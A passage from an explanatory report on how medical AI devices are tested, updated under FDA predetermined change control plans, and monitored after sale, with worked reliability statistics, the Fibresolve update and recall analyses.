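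Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely and that a tester can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. A retinal screening program in a clinic is much closer to this case than flight controls are.

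Littlewood and Strigini reached their conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. An observer who starts with no knowledge and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. In one of their examples, an observer who gives even odds on a million failure-free hours after the same test must have given the software a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test. The test raised that chance by only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior belief.

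### Evidence from before the test

The usual reply is that assessors have knowledge before the test starts and should use it. For the new contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues suppose that doctors expect it to resemble the old one, with a 95% chance that its reaction rate is below 0.75%. With this assumption, the upper bound after the same 167 patients is 0.11% instead of 1.8%.

They also argue that a deliberately pessimistic figure can backfire. A newborn girl tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. Her chance of having the disorder was about 2% if her doctors took the rule-of-three bound as the false alarm rate and about 5% if they used the best estimate, so the pessimistic figure made the disorder look less likely.

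The argument is a good one for a doctor who has to make a decision. A regulator has a different problem, because the prior belief may come from the company that wants to sell the product. Conservative Bayesian inference tries to deal with this by asking for less. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, set out the basic version. The assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target *ε*, and wants to know whether it is below a looser limit *b*. The method then assumes the worst that this belief allows: a rate of exactly *ε* if the belief is right, and just above *b* if it is wrong. After *n* trials without failure, the confidence that the rate is within *b* is at least

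*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

If the target failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the target is met needs 830 trials to reach 95% confidence that the limit is met, compared with 2,995 under the classical formula. An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs 3,270, more than the classical formula requires. For the aviation requirement, even an assessor who starts out 90% confident in a rate ten times better than required still needs about 95,000 years of testing.

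*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much more testing a cautious assessor can need. An assessor who considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely needs 4,602 trials without failure to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. A more cautious assessor, who commits only to the probabilities that this belief gives to three ranges of failure rate and assumes the worst within each, needs 46,861. With some choices of range, no number of successes is enough after a single failure.

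*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests basing the prior belief about a neural network on how engineers built, trained and verified it. This could eventually help, but today's proofs mostly cover tiny changes to known inputs, so they are weak support for 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### What breaks the calculation

All these figures assume, among other things, that the trials are independent. But failures often come in clusters. A driverless car that meets a sudden change in conditions, for example, may make several mistakes in a row. Suppose a component fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall, but in runs that average ten failures. A new run then starts only about once in 10,000 inputs, so the tester needs about 30,000 trials instead of 2,995.

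Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered a cautious assessor with a 5% suspicion that test results cluster. As perfect results accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero, because an extremely long perfect run is also what a tester would see if the test cases were too easy or the checking was broken. Although this is a worst case, a very long run without failures is a good reason to check the test.

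The trials must also resemble real use. If a component fails on 10% of hard inputs and never on easy ones, it will fail 0.1% of the time in a test with 1% hard inputs, but 0.5% of the time in a hospital where 5% of inputs are hard. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. The calculation is invalid when someone chooses inputs to cause failures.

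The tester also needs correct reference answers. If 1% of them are wrong, a perfect component will appear to fail on 1% of cases, and someone has to re-examine every apparent failure. Wrong reference answers that hide real failures are worse, because nobody re-examines cases that appear to pass. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If a tester would notice only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

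Sometimes the right answer cannot be observed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a driverless car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, an analyst has to reconstruct whether the car would have hit anything. Their illustrative log has 50,000 decisions with two misses and two false alarms, which gives an exact bound for misses of about 1 in 7,900. If the analysts had wrongly marked five other misses as correct, the true bound would be 1 in 3,800. Salako and Muhammad leave such labelling errors out of their model, but they show that a log which lumps misses and false alarms together can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

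Test evidence applies to the version tested. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the software. Retraining a model changes its parameters, so earlier trials do not count directly towards the new version.

Even if all of this holds, the result is an average. For example, a program might be tested on 1,000 patients with a disease, 50 of whom were scanned on an older type of machine. If it catches 874 of the other 950 (92%) but only 25 of these 50, its overall sensitivity is 89.9%, with a lower bound of about 88%. It would pass a requirement of 85% while missing half the cases from the older machines.

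A trial the size of IDx-DR's, with 198 cases of disease, would include about ten patients from a group that makes up 5% of the total. Even if the program caught all ten, the lower bound on its sensitivity for that group would be only 74%. Similarly, of 2,995 trials without a failure, about 150 would come from the 5% group, so the upper bound on that group's failure rate would be 2%, twenty times the overall bound. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 60,000 randomly chosen cases, or 2,995 recruited from the group. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, estimates a separate failure probability for each situation. This can expose a weak group only if someone has thought to define it, and each estimate rests on fewer trials.

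### Which rates are within reach

A clinical trial with a few hundred to a few thousand patients can establish failure rates from several per cent down to about 1 in 1,000. Establishing the lowest rates requires an almost perfect result. If IDx-DR had caught all 198 cases, its makers could have claimed only that it misses fewer than 1.5% of cases.

Automated testing on stored or simulated inputs can establish much lower failure rates. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a thousand computers could run 3 billion tests in about three and a half days, enough in theory to exclude a rate of one failure in a billion inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has relaxed the limits they described in 1993, and say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. But they add that the main doubt then becomes whether the test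 equipment and the reference answers are trustworthy.

When a human must judge a classifier's answers, labelling takes most of the effort. If an expert needs one minute per case, labelling 30,000 cases takes 500 hours, which is feasible and can exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Excluding a rate of 1 in a million requires 3 million cases, or about 28 years of full-time work. Testing can therefore realistically establish rates near 1 in a million mainly where a program can check the answers reliably and the tester has millions of independent inputs that resemble real use.

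Neither kind of testing can show that a continuously running system fails less than once in a billion hours. A tester also cannot establish a failure rate well below the error rate of the reference answers, however many trials the computers run.

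## How can a cleared model be changed without a new review?

A maker normally has to file a new submission and wait months for a decision before changing a cleared model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To avoid this, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan together with the device, the maker can release any listed change that passes its tests without filing again.

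### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019 and began authorising them around 2020, before any statute mentioned them. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which exempts a change from a new premarket submission if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. The FDA finalised this guidance in December 2024 and reissued it under the same title in August 2025.

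Most of the guidance consists of recommendations, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law. But if a maker departs from an authorised plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

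The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. It also states how often the model will be updated, whether software or people will make the updates, and whether every device will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, adding an input such as the patient's age, and improving performance for a subgroup of the already authorised patient population.

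The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four elements:

- Data management: how the maker will collect new data, determine the right answer for each case, and keep the test data away from the developers. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- Retraining: which parts of the software may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a sign of drift.
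- Performance evaluation: the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance. The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version.
- Update procedures: how the new version will reach users, what the maker will tell them about it, and how the maker will monitor it and, if necessary, restore the old one.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Changes that are safe individually can be harmful together. For example, retraining a model to reduce false alarms and accepting images from a poorer camera might each pass their own tests but together cause the model to miss cases.

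The FDA authorises a plan before the future version exists, so reviewers have to judge whether the test is strict enough that any version passing it would be acceptable. Every change on the list must meet the same legal standard as the device itself.

### Changes that need a new submission

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also expects a plan to leave out most changes to the indications for use (the condition and patients the device is for), because reviewers would find it difficult to judge in advance whether those changes are safe.

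The guidance illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices. One program analyses photographs of skin lesions for primary care doctors, and its plan allows new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker can add two such phones without a new submission, but must file one to use a heat-sensing camera, which the plan does not mention, or to release a version for patients to use themselves, which introduces risks that nobody assessed. Another program checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. If its maker also trains it to detect collapsed lungs, the maker must file a new submission even after finding that it does so equally accurately, because the plan does not list that task. For the same reason, a plan would not cover an unexpected change by the company that supplies a model inside the device.

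The FDA wants the protocol to state that if a listed change fails its test, the maker will record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when, say, a file was corrupted, but a second test also gives a bad update another chance to pass. The evidence for an outside cause should therefore be convincing regardless of the second result.

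The guidance's ventilator example shows how closely a change and its test belong together. The software recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician then enters. Its maker had too little data on patients with a particular condition, so the plan allows retraining for those patients at individual sites. The aim is to reduce the variability of two recommended settings, the volume of air per breath and per minute, to within a stated percentage. (The FDA writes "±x%", but expects real plans to give specific figures whenever possible.)

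In one example, the maker retrains the model on new data and tests it by the planned methods, which include criteria for patient outcomes and adverse events. The model passes, so the maker installs it at the relevant sites and updates the labelling without a new submission. In a second example, the maker makes the same change but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission. The stricter treatment makes sense because the reference standard defines the right answers, and a maker who could change them after authorisation could get almost any model through the test.

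### Fibresolve, an update under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and doctors sometimes need a surgical biopsy to be sure, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised Fibresolve, together with a change plan, through the De Novo route in 2024 (DEN220040). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update that followed. The paper lists Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, among its authors' affiliations.

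Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 combines the original network with a second one, which also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these values is missing, the program uses version 1.

The plan required version 2 to meet the original device's statistical endpoints, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The developers also had to show that neither measure was more than ten percentage points worse than in version 1. They trained the new network on the patients they had used to develop version 1. The test set was the same 300 patients used to validate version 1, 83 of whom had IPF, and it included none of the training patients.

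| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 (95% interval) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% (34.4–55.3%) | 30% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% (83.0–91.7%) | 80% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% (42.2–71.5%) | – |
| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% (76.0–90.4%) | – |

Version 2 passed. Across all 300 patients, its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher than version 1's, with an interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher, so a loss of ten points is very unlikely. On the thin-slice scans, the kind the product is meant for, version 2 found one more patient with IPF and gave two fewer false alarms.

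The evidence that version 2 is better is weaker than the evidence that it is not much worse. The two versions disagreed on only ten of the 300 patients, and the published counts imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the improvement as modest and not statistically significant. Neither version is good at finding early disease, since both had a sensitivity of 11.8% among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the predicted value.

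The criteria allowed a considerable drop in sensitivity. A new version with a true sensitivity of 32% would be above the threshold and within ten points of version 1, but it would find about a fifth fewer patients than version 1. Low sensitivity can be acceptable for this product, because a correct positive result may spare a patient a biopsy and a negative one leaves the doctor with the usual options. In the 124 thin-slice cases that doctors could not confirm as IPF without a biopsy, version 2 detected 56% of those with the disease. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compare this with a 36% diagnostic yield for biopsies taken through the airways.

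The age of the data is also a weakness. The scans came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018, so the test could not show how version 2 performs on newer scanners. For this reason, the FDA asks makers in its guidance to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data.

### How adaptive are authorised devices?

Fibresolve's update replaced one locked model with another. The plan made the replacement easier, but the program did not learn from the patients it assessed.

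The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, and changes that differ from one hospital or patient to the next. The FDA says only that it "will consider" plans for automatic changes. It notes that they are more complex, suggests that makers set clear limits on how far the software can change itself, and recommends discussing such plans with the agency before filing. The guidance names no authorised device that learns in use, and in its hypothetical examples the manufacturer retrains the model. A device with a plan is therefore best understood as a series of locked versions, unless its record shows otherwise.

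News reports can overstate what a plan allows. In August 2026, Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reported that GE HealthCare could now deploy new models automatically in MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, a program that outlines organs on scans before radiotherapy. GE HealthCare had already announced the clearance on 4 June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to GE HealthCare's AI-Enabled Auto-Contouring Software* (2026). The FDA record that appears to match, K253270, omits the version number, and 510k Database's *K253270 Contour ProtégéAI+* dates the decision to 27 March.

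The FDA's letter for K253270 confirms that the agency reviewed and cleared a change plan, and AuntMinnie's *GEHC nets FDA clearance for MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0* describes the plan as a framework for introducing future model updates. Such a plan can cover manual updates, automatic updates or both, so having one does not show that the program updates itself. Automatic delivery would also differ from learning in use, because engineers can write and test an update before it is installed automatically, as they do with phone software.

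Most makers have not sought a plan. Almarie and colleagues found one in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or about 17%. Of the 28, 15 were radiology devices and 17 came from US companies. Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers are still unsure how to use the plans. Another likely reason is that the final guidance appeared on 4 December 2024, after most of these makers had filed.

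### Many small losses

Small losses can add up over a series of updates, just as they can over a chain of 510(k) comparisons. If a plan allows each update to be up to five points worse than the version before, an update that loses two points will pass a large enough test, and so will the next one. Drug researchers call this bio-creep when it happens across a series of drugs, each tested against the last. The risk is greater for software, because updates can come much faster than new devices or drugs.

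Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem with simulations. They call an update from model *f* to model *f*′ acceptable if

*m*ₖ(*f*′) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − *ε*ₖ for every measure *k*, and *m*ₖ(*f*′) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one

Here *m*ₖ is a measure such as sensitivity and *ε*ₖ is the permitted loss, five percentage points in the simulations. The permitted loss is useful because it lets a maker accept slightly lower specificity in return for higher sensitivity. But a maker can also repeat such trades in alternating directions until both measures are lower than they were at the start.

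In one simulation, the maker did that. Each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures swapped roles with each proposal. Any two successive updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, although each update was acceptable by the definition. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with several approval policies. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final model.

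| Approval policy | Models slowly decline | Models improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each model only with the latest version allowed bio-creep. Under that policy, about nine updates were approved, sensitivity fell by seven points, and specificity fell by nearly as much. Comparing with the original prevented most of that loss but worked badly in the other simulation. Once the models had improved well beyond the original, an update much worse than the latest version could still beat the original, so part of the improvement was lost. Only comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

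The error budget addresses a separate problem, which is that even a good test sometimes passes a bad update by chance. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing and a maker proposes 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Feng and colleagues limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each new proposal uses some of this allowance until its test drops out of the window. The policy compares a proposal with the oldest approved version first and stops as soon as the proposal fails a comparison. This fixed order lets the policy run every comparison at the same error level without dividing the allowance between them.

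This caution delays improvements. In a third simulation, the maker kept retraining a simple model on growing data, so that most updates were improvements. Sensitivity ended at about 95% under every policy that allowed updates. Averaged over the whole period, it was 92% when every update was approved automatically, 84% when each had to pass a comparison with the latest version, and 82.5% with the error budget, compared with 57% when no updates were allowed. When a regulator waits for proof of improvement, patients who come early in such a period are assessed with a less sensitive model.

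A more serious limit is that these policies assume the patients and the data stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, so that a bad update looked good in some periods, the error-budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. Makers often retrain because patients, scanners or medical practice have changed, so the method is weakest in one of the situations where they most want to use it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval rules meant to limit errors even when the data shift.

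Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that their error-controlling policies cannot limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between, instead of relying on a fully automatic approach.

The FDA's guidance contains part of the remedy. A maker who compares each new version with both the original and the previous one cannot let performance fall far below the original. But an improvement can still be lost. Suppose retraining raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%, and the plan permits a loss of five points in each comparison. Later versions could have sensitivities of 86%, 82% and 78%, and all would be acceptable. To protect the gain, the plan would have to compare each new version with the best one so far.

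Under section 515C, a maker that uses a 510(k) device with a plan as a predicate must compare its new product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. Updates that the agency never reviewed individually therefore cannot lower the standard for the next product. A modified version can serve as a predicate only once the FDA clears it in a later submission.

### Using the same test set again

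Bio-creep can happen even when every test is fair. Reusing a test set, as the maker of IDx-DR did, adds a separate problem, because the test becomes less fair with each use.

Chance alone can make a new version look much better than it is. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a program, each with a true sensitivity of 87%, and tests them all on the same 100 patients with a disease. If the versions make mistakes independently, the best will score about 93%. A developer who reports only that score will claim a six-point improvement that does not exist. Real versions of one program share most of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but picking the best score still favours the new version.

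Separating the training and test data in the Fibresolve update does not remove this risk. No patient was in both sets, so the model could not memorise the answers, but the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on the 300 test patients. With a single planned change, the resulting bias is probably small. If the maker used the same patients for versions 3, 4 and 5, the results would become steadily less convincing. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not a new, independent validation. They also argue, correctly, that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision, so makers will want to do this.

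Fresh data is the most reliable remedy. The method of Feng and colleagues tests each proposal only on patients whose data arrive after the developer has submitted it, so the developer cannot have tuned the model to those patients. This works well when the right answer is known soon, but it is harder for a disease like IPF, where the final diagnosis took a median of 213 days in the Fibresolve test group.

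Another approach is to limit what developers learn from each test. Organisers of machine-learning competitions face the same problem, because entrants repeatedly submit models to be scored on the same hidden data. In one method, the organiser reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. Feng and colleagues point out that such methods cannot evaluate an update that needs a measurement nobody took from the patients in the stored data. Fibresolve's developers were fortunate that their records included lung capacity for 271 of the 300 patients.

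In its guidance, the FDA asks makers who plan to use test data several times how they will prevent bias, but it sets no limit on the number of uses and requires no particular method.

### Similar rules abroad

Japan introduced a comparable route, called IDATEN, in 2020. The regulator confirms a plan of changes in advance, and the maker then notifies the regulator of each change instead of applying for a new approval.

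In the European Union, Article 43(4) of the AI Act (2024) applies to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after sale. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it for the first assessment, the change does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. Unlike this clause, the FDA's plans also cover updates to locked models.

EU device law does not yet provide for predetermined change control plans. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain that an update to an AI device may count as a significant change and require a new assessment, and that makers often respond by selling a model that never changes. The European Commission proposed adding these plans to the device regulations in December 2025, and the proposal was still going through the legislative process in late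 August 2026. The AI Act has a clause on planned changes, but makers of medical devices will not benefit from it soon, because a separate law adopted in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to August 2028.

The FDA and its counterparts also develop common guidance through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. According to Freyer and colleagues, the forum's 2025 guidance on software risk includes how a maker manages changes among the factors to consider.

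Freyer and colleagues, whose affiliations include the device maker Philips, welcome the EU proposal but consider it incomplete. A plan covers only changes that the maker can foresee when applying, and they argue that makers of innovative products often cannot foresee them. Their examples of products that plans do not accommodate are a diagnostic model that keeps learning from new data and an AI agent that consults a database whose contents change. They describe the limits correctly, but their objection is less persuasive as a criticism of the plans, because a regulator can authorise a future version in advance only if the maker has specified the change and the test. If a system may change in any direction, nobody can choose the right test beforehand, and the regulator would have to rely on finding failures after they occur.

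## Does surveillance after sale catch the failures that testing missed?

US law requires device makers to report certain failures once a product is in use. The main rule, part 803 of title 21, dates from 1995, and the reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and artificial hips. It suits parts that break, but a classifier can get steadily worse without causing any event that must be reported.

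### Reports, recalls and ordered studies

A manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction, meaning a failure to perform as intended, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. It usually has 30 days to report, but only five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Doctors' offices don't have to report anything, which matters for a program like IDx-DR that screens patients in primary care.

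Patients and clinicians can also file reports voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it planned would replace MAUDE by the end of May and show reports in real time. The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-July, shows that MAUDE was still in use after May.

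If a device turns out to be defective or a risk to health, the maker may have to recall it, which means correcting it or removing it from use. Makers start most recalls themselves. A software recall often consists of an update or a warning to users, without the device being returned.

The FDA can also order a surveillance study of a class II or class III device under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if, for example, the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The agency can also make a study a condition of premarket approval, but most AI devices reach the market by another route.

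### Why a wrong answer rarely counts as a malfunction

When an infusion pump stops, a nurse can see that and an engineer can take the pump apart, so one report may be enough to reveal the fault. One missed case of diabetic eye disease reveals much less, because IDx-DR misses about 13% of cases even when it works as expected. If a group of clinics used the program on 200 patients with the disease each year, it would miss about 26 of them if it worked as well as in the trial and about 46 if its sensitivity had fallen by ten points, but no single missed case would show that the program had got worse.

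Each report concerns one event, so it also cannot show whether a program's predicted probabilities are well calibrated, as *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction may still have been sound, because it allowed a 20% chance of that outcome. But if the program gives an 80% chance to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the group's results show that it is badly miscalibrated.

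Some failures give nobody a reason to file a report. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage program so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. The doctors are unlikely to call this a malfunction, and the maker may never hear of it.

Analysts cannot calculate a device's failure rate from the reports. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)*, the database cannot establish how common an event is, partly because many events go unreported and partly because it lacks data on how often people use each device. Fifty reports could come from a thousand uses or from ten million.

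### Adverse-event reports on AI devices

Babic and colleagues collected the MAUDE reports on AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Their dataset has 823 devices but only 943 reports, filed between 2010 and 2023. Two product types account for 594 of the reports, or 63%: a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes by mass spectrometry, and a blood glucose meter from DarioHealth. These products may have more users, or makers who report more diligently, so the counts don't show that either is worse than others. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product types in their table account for only 82%.

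Of the 943 reports, 857 describe malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. A report of an injury or death does not necessarily mean that the device was at fault. Both people who died used the glucose meter, and neither report gives a reason to blame it. In one injury report, a HeartFlow analysis of a patient's heart had come back negative, and the patient later developed serious chest pain. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its human analysts. On the other hand, the only two reports about a platform for monitoring heart rates remotely both described a failure to send an emergency alert to the right people.

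Many reports also lack basic facts. The date of the event is missing from 32% of the reports on AI devices, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%. None of the AI reports includes the location of the event, which would be particularly useful in reports on trained models because a model may work well in one hospital and badly in another.

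More than a million reports in the wider database from September 2019 to December 2022 were late or had missing or invalid dates, according to a BMJ analysis described in *Study: Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). Some events are also filed in summary reports, in which a maker groups several events together. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended a programme of this kind, but it let the practice continue through exemptions that it never made public, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026). A later BMJ study found that about 11% of the summary reports it examined wrongly gave the number of events as one, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

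Faster publication will not fix this, because even a real-time database would not show how many times a device was used and would contain only events that someone had recognised as failures.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are better evidence than adverse-event reports, because a maker starts a recall only after concluding that something is wrong. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to its recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events, and delays or loss of function caused 44.

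Makers began 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, about twice the share earlier research found for 510(k) devices in general. Correcting the fault could take much longer, and 108 recalls were still open at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years.

Lee and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predicted a recall. Devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon, but the companies may also sell more units and have larger departments looking for faults, and either could lead to more recalls.

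A newer analysis makes the link with clinical validation look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
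| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But the recall rate differed even more between software alone and software combined with hardware, and two thirds of the recalled devices contained hardware, so some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with a trained model. Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to account for several characteristics at once. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, but the wide intervals around these figures almost entirely overlap. Their estimates may also understate the benefit of a study, because the statistical model adjusts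 for problems that users reported, which are one way poor validation would lead to a recall.

Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that makers publish in 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no matching report in either. Inconsistent product names may have hidden some matches, but about half of these recalls seem to have come without a prior public warning. Among the recalled devices that did have reports, the most common problem was how people used the product, followed by software faults and wrong output.

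A recall rate of 5% or 6% includes only devices whose faults the makers have found, and many of the devices were only a year or two old, so it should not be read as a failure rate. More than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved in the past decade have had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. The lower figure for AI devices may reflect lower risk, less time on the market or faults that nobody has noticed.

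### Monitoring a model in use

The alternative to waiting for reports is to keep measuring the model's performance. The main reason to do so is drift, a change over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the right answer, that alters how well the model works. A hospital might buy a new scanner whose images look different from those in the training data. Or a new vaccine might make a disease rarer among patients with the same symptoms, so that a risk score based on those symptoms becomes too high. Neither change is an adverse event under the reporting rules.

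Monitoring starts with a log in which the hospital or the maker records, for each case, the model version, the inputs, the score, whether the score crossed the threshold, the site and equipment, and what the clinician did next. Someone then has to find the right answer, which may come from a biopsy, a specialist's examination, a later event such as a return to hospital, or experts re-reading a random sample of the images.

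The last step is to decide when the errors have become too frequent. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, does this by keeping a running score *S*, which starts at zero and changes after each case:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ)

The chart raises an alarm when the score *S* reaches a limit *h*. To watch for missed cases, the analyst chooses an acceptable miss rate *p*₀ and a higher rate *p*₁ that the chart should detect. The weight *w* is ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) after a miss and ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) after a correct detection, so a miss raises the score and a correct detection lowers it. Because the score can't go below zero, a long good period can't push it so low that a later decline is hidden.

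If the pneumonia classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and the hospital wants to know if it falls to 80%, the miss rates are 0.1 and 0.2. The weights are then about +0.69 for a miss and −0.12 for a detection. Scaling and rounding them gives +6 and −1. Starting from 0, one miss followed by three detections gives a score of 3, while four misses in a row give 24.

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. These are the averages for this chart, starting from zero and counting only patients who have pneumonia:

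| Limit | Cases until a false alarm, if sensitivity is still 90% | Cases until an alarm, if sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 247 | 37 |
| 30 | 923 | 61 |
| 40 | 3,040 | 85 |

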